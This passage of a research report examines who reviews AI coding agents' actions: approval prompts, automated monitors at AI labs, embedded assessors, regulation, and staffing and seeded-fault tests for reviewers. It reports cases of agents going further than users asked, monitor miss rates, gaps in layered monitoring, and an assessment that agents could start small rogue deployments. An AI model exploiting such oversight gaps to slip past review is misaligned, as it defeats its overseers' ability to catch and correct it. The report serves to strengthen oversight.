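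Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. People may have become less attentive, or the agent may be proposing fewer bad commands. The seeded experiment with paid testers is much better evidence of inattention than either figure.

Users' settings are more informative, because someone who turns prompts off has clearly chosen not to review each action. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or another language, so in practice the agent can do almost anything.

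These settings reduce the share of faulty actions that people see, which is the first factor in the formula for oversight quality. If faults are equally common in all sessions and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, even a perfect reviewer can catch at most 75% of faulty actions through prompts. The broad rules lower that limit further.

People use approval prompts less as they gain experience. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have partly replaced approving each step with intervening when something looks wrong.

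That might be a sensible use of limited attention. It might also be a sign of complacency, since people can interrupt only if they notice a problem. The records don't show which explanation is right, because an interruption may just add a new request, and users who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

When an automated monitor answers most approval prompts, few reach the user. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, reports that only about 7% of chats using its automated check interrupt the user at all. Prompts this rare should cause less approval fatigue, but the developer is also more likely to be absorbed in something else when one arrives.

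### Harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automated check (2.4%). Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

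Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested. This fits the paid testers' poor results, but it doesn't show that manual approval caused more harm.

Differences in flagging alone could produce the gap. Suppose six of 10,000 manual sessions and six of 10,000 automated ones were seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all 12. If they flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones overall, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones would be seriously harmful, even though both modes were equally safe. Sessions with the automated check can run longer without stopping, which might give the systems more chances to flag something harmless. The bias could also run the other way, and the real gap would then be larger.

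Anthropic's advice may also have influenced which mode people chose. In March 2026, two months before the first of these sessions, Anthropic warned that the automated check could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have done their most dangerous work with manual approval, so more harm would have occurred in that mode even if their review was excellent.

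A fair test would assign similar sessions to each mode at random, then grade a random sample of all of them, flagged or not.

### The case for review by the person who gave the task

The person who gave the agent its task knows what they wanted, and tests by Anthropic show how useful that knowledge can be, even though the usage records make human review look weak. In March 2026, Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows whether they agreed to that, while a colleague reading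 the same record would also have to guess.

Knowing the subject also seems to help people rescue a task that is going wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model rated how well the user in each session understood the task. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. The ratings measured knowledge of the task rather than of programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached confirmed success only slightly more often than people in other jobs (34% compared with 29%).

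The result is partly circular, though, because the model rated users as more expert if they tended to correct the agent. Someone who happened to catch a mistake would look more expert as a result. The analysis also doesn't compare the person who gave the task with an equally knowledgeable colleague who didn't, which is the comparison that matters most for staffing.

### How much of the code the developer still knows

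Developers who write their own code know how it works, but when an agent writes it, they may know only what it is for. Anthropic found that in a typical Claude Code session, the user makes about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change or which commands to run.

One developer described their own understanding of code an agent had written to Dhanorkar and colleagues as "very surface level". When they wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, they had to spend quite a while working out how the code was organised. Another compared understanding such code to reading someone else's handwriting. Some also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

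The amount of reading adds to the problem. An agent writes about 2,400 words per instruction on average, and a typical session has about four instructions. Experts get about 3,200 words per instruction and novices about 600, so the people best qualified to review an agent's work also have the most to read. At 240 words a minute, an expert would need about 13 minutes to read the response to each instruction, although not every word needs the same attention.

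Using agents for a long time may also weaken the skills that review requires. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which people get less practice as a machine does more, and are less prepared when it fails. Their concern is reasonable, but they rely partly on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with AI. Nobody seems to have measured how reviewers' detection rate changes over months or years of overseeing agents.

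The interviews also don't show how many faults developers miss in code they didn't write. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same faults in the same program and comparing three reviewers: the person who wrote it, someone who had an agent write it, and someone who had never seen it. If the person who used an agent did no better than the one who had never seen the program, the argument based on familiarity with the code would fail, though the argument based on knowing its purpose might still hold.

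For now, the argument for the dual-role reviewer is strongest for faults that conflict with what the user wanted, such as an unrequested change or an action that goes too far. It is weaker for mistakes deep inside the code, like the labels that were off by one frame. A dedicated reviewer could learn some of the work's purpose from the plans and standing instructions that careful developers already write. But developers find it hard to write down everything that seems obvious to them, so the reviewer would still need to ask them questions.

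The laboratory team that Passi and Singh observed had most of the advantages of both kinds of reviewer. Its members had designed the tasks, knew the scientific methods, and were there to evaluate agents rather than fit review around other work. They still accepted the result based on one fly until they checked how the agent had reached it.

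## What AI labs disclose about who reviews their agents

AI labs use agents for their own coding and research, sometimes with access to the computers that train new models. The labs have published a fair amount about the programs that monitor these agents, but much less about the people who review what the programs flag.

### Alerts at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an automated monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, one of the company's most powerful models, read everything the coding agent saw and did, including its reasoning. Over five months it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams.

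The 99.9% figure is the share of traffic that a program scanned, and it doesn't show what share of faults a person saw. The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mainly from bespoke or local setups. If those setups are riskier than usual, they could contain far more than 0.1% of the faults.

OpenAI also said that more severe cases went to human review within 30 minutes. That figure doesn't include the wait before a reviewer opens the case, which would average another 22 minutes for someone working in the mixture of 10- and 50-minute blocks described earlier.

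OpenAI's figure of a thousand alerts in five months works out to about nine per working day. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 330 hours, or 40% of one person's working time. At two hours each, they would keep two or three people busy full time. Reviewing them could therefore be a side duty for one person or the job of a small dedicated team. It could also be spread across 20 people who each get an alert every second day, while doing other work, and never see enough real cases to get good at recognising them.

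### What employees notice

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, and others that nobody had reported. If any of those extra cases were real, a lab that relied on its staff to notice problems would have missed them.

That isn't surprising, because employees who use an agent are in much the same position as the developer with the billing bug. They may also notice something odd and not report it, because it did no harm or looked like an ordinary bug.

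The comparison is a weak test of the monitor, though, because employees tend to report problems that are easy to notice, and a monitor probably catches those easily too. Suppose 100 sessions go wrong, 20 obviously and 80 subtly. Employees report 10 of the obvious ones. The monitor catches all 20 obvious ones but only 30 of the subtle ones. It has then flagged everything that employees reported, plus 40 sessions they didn't, and still missed half of the bad sessions.

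The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported only five cases, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still catch all five about 24% of the time. Reports of cases the monitor missed are more useful, since a single confirmed miss proves that the monitor has a gap.

OpenAI has since described harder tests in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). They include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors), and audits of current internal traffic. An audit that includes unflagged sessions can find faults that both the monitor and the staff missed.

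But an audit has to be large when faults are rare. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among a million sessions, that would be 1,000 bad ones. This limit holds only if the auditors recognise every fault they read, which the full-time security analysts described earlier did not.

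### People at the end of the chain

By October, OpenAI's system had four automated layers: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Humans responded after all four.

This should help the people at the end, because a larger share of the sessions that reach them will be real problems. They also depend on the earlier layers to pass bad sessions on. If a bad session must pass through all four layers in turn, and each layer passes on 95% of the bad sessions it receives, only about 81% will reach a person.

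A reviewer who receives a finished investigation may check whether its conclusion sounds reasonable instead of reading the session, much as some developers skim an agent's summary of its own work. OpenAI could measure this by including a few investigations with deliberately wrong conclusions among those it sends to reviewers.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports would be more useful for judging oversight if they also recorded who received the alert, when that person opened it, and what else they were working on.

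### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the automated check described earlier is the default for all internal use of Claude Code. Anthropic has described three actions that the check stopped inside the company. In each case, the agent either found a safer way to proceed or went back to the user. Any person the agent consulted was therefore the one who had given it the task and was presumably waiting for the result.

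That person may not be the one who would bear the loss. In one of the three cases, the agent was about to shut down hundreds of processors that were running training jobs, some of which may well have belonged to colleagues.

Anthropic has published error rates for the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. Anthropic's 13.6% figure for people comes from paid testers, not from anyone who reviews the company's own agents.

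The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against models that might undermine human control. It did not specify who would review the reasoning that the monitor flags or how much time they would have.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR received non-public information about how all three companies and Meta used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

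The report doesn't show which company reviews its agents best. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and could redact or anonymise details. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central. METR disclosed all this and kept control of the final text, which didn't need the companies' approval.

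### Outside assessors inside the labs

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside the labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic supplies their equipment and office space.

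A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of these assessors published further details, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

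| Assessor | Lab and length of stay | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, since October 2026 | Risks from Anthropic's models, using internal tools |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect it |
| METR | OpenAI, length not announced | One very large training run, including failures that monitors may have missed; a test of the monitors may follow |
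| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks from early December 2026 | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | OpenAI, length not announced | Model internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these assignments consists of answering an agent's prompts or working through daily alerts. Apollo Research's comes closest, because it will review behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged during internal use, but its job is to judge whether a general claim about the models holds, not to stop a particular agent. Embedded assessors are more like the NRC teams that visited nuclear plants after an event than like the technical advisor on shift.

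Outside assessors are a poor substitute for reviewers, but they could be good at testing them. METR's search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed tests detection, and an assessor could also test the human reviewers by planting failures for them to find. Assessors also have less to gain from a flattering result. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot apart from the use of computing power, equipment and workspace.

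### Could an assessor find out how review is staffed?

An assessor who wanted to know whether OpenAI's reviewers have enough time would need to talk to those reviewers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

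These limits matter more for staffing than for many technical questions. A record of an agent's session can show that nobody stopped the agent, but not that the person on duty was in a meeting or had a deadline that afternoon. Colleagues would know that and might mention it in their messages.

Even if an employee told an assessor, the public might not find out. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

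OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Critics were partly comparing the programme with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of the promise but is still worth having, which seems right, since nobody had forced OpenAI to let the assessors in.

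OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be the models that run OpenAI's own agents. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, so someone will be able to act on them, but outsiders won't be able to check whether anyone has.

METR's broader access at Anthropic has met a similar obstacle. In November 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move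 faster. Disclosing how many people review alerts would hardly help them do that, so Anthropic has less reason to redact that number.

### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule about who may oversee an AI system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. The article leaves the organisation free to decide how to use its own resources for oversight and doesn't forbid giving an overseer another job, though the required support arguably includes enough time.

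The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. This rule sets the number of reviewers but doesn't specify what other duties they may have.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that writes code inside an AI lab would usually fall into neither group, so Article 26 wouldn't cover the people who review it.

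Other rules apply to the developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks including loss of control, explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Californian law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Anonymity may encourage employees to report dangers they notice, but it doesn't give anyone time to look for them.

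In the newest American commitments, which are voluntary, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could meet the December deadline with a team whose members all have other jobs. The January standards could rule that out, or at least require companies to disclose it.

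No rule in force seems to bar people who oversee AI agents from having other duties. A regulator could copy the rule for ships' lookouts, which bars other duties by default but allows exceptions, without deciding that every kind of agent needs a dedicated reviewer.

### The figures that are missing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish any of the following about the people who review their own agents:

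- how many there are;
- how many hours they spend on review, and how long their shifts last;
- what other duties they have, and which come first when both are urgent;
- what share of real faults they catch.

The number of reviewers would mean little without the hours they spend reviewing. Ten people who review full time provide 400 hours a week, while ten engineers who each review for two hours a week provide 20. The list of duties matters too, because the hours alone wouldn't show whether someone can put other work aside when an alert arrives.

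Labs have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed rota could show an attacker when nobody is watching, and an agent might come across published details of its own oversight. If a lab has only a few reviewers, publishing a detection rate could also reveal how well identifiable people do their jobs. But these objections apply much less to aggregate figures, such as the hours of review per 1,000 alerts over a year. A lab could also give the details to an embedded assessor, who would publish only whether the staffing looked adequate.

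Detection rates would be the hardest figures to compare. A lab that tests its reviewers by planting obvious faults can report a higher rate than one that plants subtle faults, even if its reviewers are worse. A lab that publishes a rate would therefore need to describe the planted faults and state how often they appeared and whether the reviewers knew they were being tested.

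## Ways to staff the review of AI agents, compared

AI labs publish too little about their reviewers for other organisations to copy their staffing, and no experiment seems to have compared two ways of staffing the review of the same agent. Anyone choosing an arrangement now has to rely on weaker evidence.

The table compares five options. Protected time means that an engineer sets aside, say, an hour a day solely for review. In the last option, an automated monitor screens every session, and dedicated reviewers read what it flags and ask the developer when they need to know what the agent was supposed to do.

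| Arrangement | Actions a person sees | Detection | Delay | Knowledge of the task | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves actions while working | All that trigger a prompt | Poor after many routine prompts | None, if the agent waits | High | Low | Scattered interruptions |
| Side duty with protected time | A queue or sample | Probably better than between other tasks | Until the next review hour | High for their own team's agents | Low to moderate | Low |
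| Rotating shift with no other duty | A queue or sample | Probably good, if turns come often | Minutes | Moderate | Moderate | Lost project time and handovers |
| Dedicated team | A queue or sample | Probably good, with most practice | Minutes | Low | High | Salaries, including idle time |
| Monitor, then dedicated reviewers who consult the developer | What the monitor flags | Probably good on flags, nil on what the monitor misses | Minutes, plus the developer's reply | Fairly high | High | A team, plus developers' answers |

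The poor detection rating for user approval is the only one based on a direct measurement, from the experiment in which paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The others are based on analogies with people who watch gauges, heart monitors and security alarms.

For an organisation that runs many agents, the last arrangement looks best. Nobody could read every session, and the monitor means that more of the sessions people read contain real faults. The reviewers have no release deadline of their own, and the developer can supply the context they lack. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged sessions to catch some of what the monitor misses.

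When a reviewer consults the developer, the developer should explain what they wanted, and the reviewer should decide whether the agent did it. The reviewer can ask "Did you want the agent to delete this branch?" because only the developer knows the answer. A reviewer who asks "Is this all right to close?" is requesting a second approval, which may add less than it seems to. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy*, a laboratory study in which two people checked the same images in turn, the second person spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with about 8.9 for the first.

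### How many reviewers a large company needs

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions every working day and a monitor flags 0.2% of them. At 15 minutes each, the 200 daily flags take 50 hours to review. That flag rate is realistic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, states that Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand.

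If a dedicated reviewer spends 60% of a seven-hour shift reviewing flags, they review for 4.2 hours, so the company needs about 12 dedicated reviewers. The rest of the shift goes to breaks, handovers and waiting for the next flag.

The company could instead send one flag a day to each of 200 engineers. If each engineer needs another 10 minutes after the review to get back into their own work, the flags take up 83 hours a day in total, almost the same as the 84 hours in the 12 reviewers' shifts. But the dedicated team's spare time keeps waits short, while the engineers' lost time has no benefit.

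The arrangements differ more in how much experience people get. If 1% of flags are real, two real cases arrive each day. On average, each engineer sees one every 100 working days, and each dedicated reviewer sees one every six. Dedicated reviewers should therefore learn sooner what a real case looks like. But they still see 99 false alarms for every real case, so they are as much at risk as the engineers of coming to expect that every flag is false.

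Rotation reduces inexperience only if the pool of reviewers is small enough. If all 200 engineers take turns filling the 12 posts for a week, each serves about one week in 17 and sees two or three real cases a year, the same as if review were a side duty. In a pool of 36 people who each serve one week in three, each person sees about 14 a year. But a smaller pool also leaves fewer trained people to call on in an emergency.

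Consulting developers adds a little to the staff time that review takes. If reviewers have a question about one flag in five, and each answer takes a developer 15 minutes including the interruption, developers spend another 10 hours a day on review, which seems reasonable for the context they provide.

### When a side duty is good enough

The near-tie on cost depends on the inputs:

| What changes | Dedicated team, paid hours a day | Spread across engineers, hours a day |
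|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 | 83 |
| A review takes 2 minutes | 14 | 40 |
| A review takes an hour | 336 | 233 |
| Each flag costs an engineer two hours in all | 84 | 400 |
| Only 4 flags arrive each day | 7 | 1.7 |

Under these assumptions, a flag that takes r minutes to review uses r/0.6 minutes of a dedicated reviewer's paid time, or r + 10 minutes of an engineer's. The two are equal when r is 15. A dedicated team uses less paid time on shorter reviews, because an engineer loses 10 minutes to the interruption however short the review is. Engineers use less on longer reviews, and may also review faster if the flag concerns code they know.

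The two-hour figure comes from Google's *Dealing with Interrupts*, a chapter on running software services, which estimates that a person loses a couple of hours of productive work to a 20-minute interruption. The estimate is based on a manager's experience rather than measurement, but even a loss of half an hour per flag would make the side duty much more expensive than the dedicated team.

Protected time avoids most of these interruptions. If 50 engineers each set aside an hour a day and read four flags in one sitting, the total is about 58 hours, including 10 minutes for each engineer to get back to other work. But a flag may then wait until the next day. If a dedicated team could also let flags wait that long, it would need less slack. With six hours of review in each seven-hour shift, nine people would be enough, for a total of 63 hours.

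A small company with four flags a day needs only an hour of review daily. A full-time reviewer would be idle most of the time, and keeping one post filled around the clock would take about five people. Protected time is good enough if the flags can wait a few hours. If some can't, an on-call engineer can take the urgent ones. Google's *Being On-Call* bases the required response time, which is minutes for some services and tens of minutes for others, on how much downtime the service can tolerate. For agents, the response time should depend on how soon a fault becomes impossible to undo.

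At the other extreme, some organisations have far too many flags for people to read. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 of them after further automated filtering. At 15 minutes each, reading all of them would take nearly 1,200 dedicated reviewers, whereas reading 50 takes 12.5 hours a week. The filter therefore affects headcount far more than the choice between engineers and a dedicated team. Reviewers also need to check whether the filter discards real cases.

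A side duty also has an advantage in a crisis. Pistillo and colleagues point out that 5,000 flags from one incident would take years to clear at 50 a week. In the invented company, a surge of 2,000 extra flags would take the 12 reviewers about 15 working days, even if they gave up all their breaks and slack. The 200 engineers could clear it in two and a half hours if they knew how to review flags. A company with a dedicated team should therefore keep some engineers trained as a reserve.

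### Testing reviewers with planted faults

An organisation can use seeded tests to find out how well any of these arrangements works. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports something suspicious, the screen immediately shows whether it was a fake. The US Transportation Security Administration uses the results to evaluate individual officers and shape their training, according to its page *Threat Image Projection*. The fakes may also improve detection by giving screeners something to find and regular feedback, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

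In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million responses to fake threat images, given by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many fakes it takes to measure one screener's skill. A score has a reliability of 0.7 if 70% of the variation between people's scores reflects real differences and the rest is luck. Reaching 0.7 took about 100 fakes per screener in periods when the average detection rate was below 90%. Over all four years, a reliability of 0.8 took 214 fakes on average and 0.9 took 481. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener.

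In covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners, who caught 79% of them on average. Screeners who did better on the fakes also did better on the real items, and a score on the fakes one standard deviation above average corresponds to catching roughly 85% of the real items. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a score of 90% on fakes doesn't mean someone catches 90% of real threats.

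A tester could do the same for agents by copying the record of an ordinary session, adding a harmful action that never ran, and placing the copy in the review queue. Suppose the invented company adds six fakes a day. They would make up about 3% of the queue and take an extra hour and a half to review.

| Who the company wants to measure | Time to collect 100 fakes |
|---|---|
| The whole group of reviewers | 17 working days |
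| One dedicated reviewer | 200 working days |
| One of 200 engineers with a side duty | More than 12 years |

With 100 fakes and a true detection rate of 80%, the measured rate will usually fall between 72% and 88%. That is precise enough to show whether an arrangement works at all, but not to rank two similar reviewers. For people who rarely review, only the group's combined rate is worth calculating.

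Fake cases placed in the review queue test only the reviewers, so an organisation that also wants to test the monitor has to plant them before the monitor. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 fakes and the reviewers recognise 70% of those, together they catch 63. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this kind of test for AI labs and say that nobody has published one covering the people who review flagged activity. They note that US regulators already require clinical laboratories to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients.

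*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a more demanding version, in which an AI system is told to sabotage work in an isolated copy of the lab's environment to measure how often the lab's oversight catches it. The paper rates the feasibility of this as only low to moderate, because the copy has to mirror real work. A company could start with altered records, which take much less work.

Airports' experience also shows how seeded tests can mislead:

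- **Fakes can look fake.** Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. An agent's record could give itself away through an odd timestamp or a file that doesn't exist.
- **People can learn the fakes.** Detection rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. Testers need to keep replacing the easy ones.
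- **People can start looking only for fakes.** A screener who learns that a suspicious item wasn't planted may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.
- **A detection rate hides false alarms.** The airport's data didn't show how often screeners wrongly stopped a harmless bag. A tester should therefore also plant sound sessions that look suspicious.

Despite these problems, seeded tests are good for comparing working conditions, because the same flaws affect each one. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) used 642,035 fakes to compare the same screeners at a noisy checkpoint and in a quiet remote room. The screeners caught slightly more in the quiet room, where someone who caught 80% of fakes at the checkpoint would catch about 82%. Differences between individual screeners were much larger, so choosing and training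 reviewers well may matter more than where they work. The screeners had no second job while screening in either place, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a side duty.

### How long a turn should last

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray screen before a break or a different task. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) say the limit doesn't come from research on X-ray screening, and they believe it comes from older experiments on vigilance. In their own four-month study at an airport, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time and 19 kept to about 20 minutes. Among those with longer turns, detection fell over time only when they had many images to judge per minute. The study may slightly understate the decline, since tired screeners could stop early and the average turn lasted 35 minutes.

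An earlier study they describe found a similar pattern. When screeners judged more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Their detection rate held steady when they worked more slowly.

Copying the 20-minute limit makes little sense for a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each flag, because the pace of work is so different. It seems better to set the length of a turn by the workload, with short turns for fast queues and longer ones for investigations. This recommendation is based on analogy, and field evidence is scarce even for older kinds of monitoring. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four real-world studies of the vigilance decrement, and the two on radar operators have conflicting results.

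The closest evidence on rotating people between review and other work comes from the Google engineering teams that keep the company's services running. Many of these teams used to spread customers' tickets (requests and less urgent faults) across everyone. *Interrupt Reduction Projects* (Beyer, Tobin and Fong-Jones, 2016) describes how engineers who concentrated on their projects missed ticket deadlines, while those who kept answering tickets made little progress on their projects.

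One team split ticket duty between two people on different continents, but each was tempted to leave the frustrating tickets for the other. The team then made one person responsible at a time, usually for a week. That person could usually clear every ticket, and the team met its response targets more often. Rotation wasn't the only cause, because the team also made other changes, including a web form that roughly halved the number of new tickets. Still, the team's experience is the best available precedent for giving review to one person at a time instead of everyone at once.

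Google's guidance suggests that people stay on call for a week at a time where possible, or at least half a day, and tells managers not to expect project work from them during that time.

Handovers need care too. STCW's *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, the international code for seafarers, requires a ship's officer to postpone the change of watch until any manoeuvre to avoid a hazard is complete. The incoming officer must check the ship's position, the condition of its equipment and any nearby hazards. A reviewer halfway through stopping an agent should likewise finish before handing over, and the next reviewer should know which investigations are open.

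### Keeping a dedicated reviewer interested

Boredom is a reasonable objection to dedicated review. In the invented company, a reviewer reads about 100 flags for each real one. But the experiments on boredom suggest that reviewers don't need to stare at a screen all day. Google lets on-call engineers do other work in quiet periods if they can drop it quickly.

Spare time may be better spent reducing false alarms. Google's ticket handlers rarely managed this while they were also answering tickets, so the team gave the work to a different person each week. The invented company could take a different reviewer off the queue each week to fix whatever keeps setting off the monitor. If that removed a quarter of the flags, the company would need nine people on the queue instead of 12, and the work would be less repetitive.

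### Power to stop an agent

Detecting a problem quickly helps little if nobody acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The account doesn't include a reason for the delay, which may have been spent investigating, but opening the alert instantly would have saved only three minutes.

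A reviewer should therefore be able to pause an agent on suspicion, without asking the person who started it. Pausing is usually easy to reverse, so it can require little proof. The decision to end the run permanently or delete its work can wait for the developer or a manager. Ship's officers have similar freedom under STCW, which instructs them not to hesitate to use the helm and engines when necessary. The OpenAI case makes the recommendation plausible, but no study has compared reviewers with and without this power.

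Pausing an agent isn't always safe, because it might be halfway through moving a database. The organisation should work out in advance how to stop each kind of task, so a reviewer doesn't have to decide under pressure.

### How to judge reviewers' work

According to the incentive models, paying reviewers by the number of flags they close would encourage quick dismissals. Detection rates from seeded tests are a better measure, and some airports use them to reward or penalise screeners. But a dedicated reviewer in the invented company, who gets one fake every two days, would need more than a year and a half to reach the 214 fakes that made airport scores reliable enough for such decisions.

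It would be safer to use the results to train individual reviewers and to judge the arrangement as a whole. If reviewers as a group miss half the fakes, the manager who sets their workload should answer for it. Reviewers should also report to someone who doesn't depend on the agents' output, so that a justified pause doesn't count against them. These suggestions rest on theory and airport practice rather than on studies of people who review agents.

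### When the roles must be separate

Several safety rules forbid a person on watch from doing anything else. A US railway rule published by FindLaw requires lookouts who warn track workers of approaching trains to give this their full attention and have no other duties. The US workplace safety agency OSHA forbids shipyards to give a fire watch other duties while welding or similar hot work is in progress. In both cases, the danger can appear at any moment and cause harm before a distracted person notices it.

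In medicine, what else a nurse may do while monitoring a sedated patient depends on how deep the sedation is. Under guidance from SGNA, an association of endoscopy nurses, a nurse monitoring an endoscopy patient may help with minor tasks that they can interrupt if the sedation is moderate, but may only observe and monitor if it is deep. Guideline Central's *Moderate Procedural Sedation and Analgesia* adds that the person who monitors must not be the one performing the procedure, and allows minor tasks only once the patient is stable.

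By analogy, a reviewer of AI agents should have no other duty while either of these is true:

- An agent could do serious harm that nobody can undo before someone busy with other work would respond, and software can't hold the action until they do.
- A single incident could make both of the person's duties urgent at once, as when an agent brings down a service that its reviewer also has to repair.

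Whatever other duties reviewers have, the user shouldn't be the only person who can approve an action that could seriously harm other people, because the user wants the task finished.

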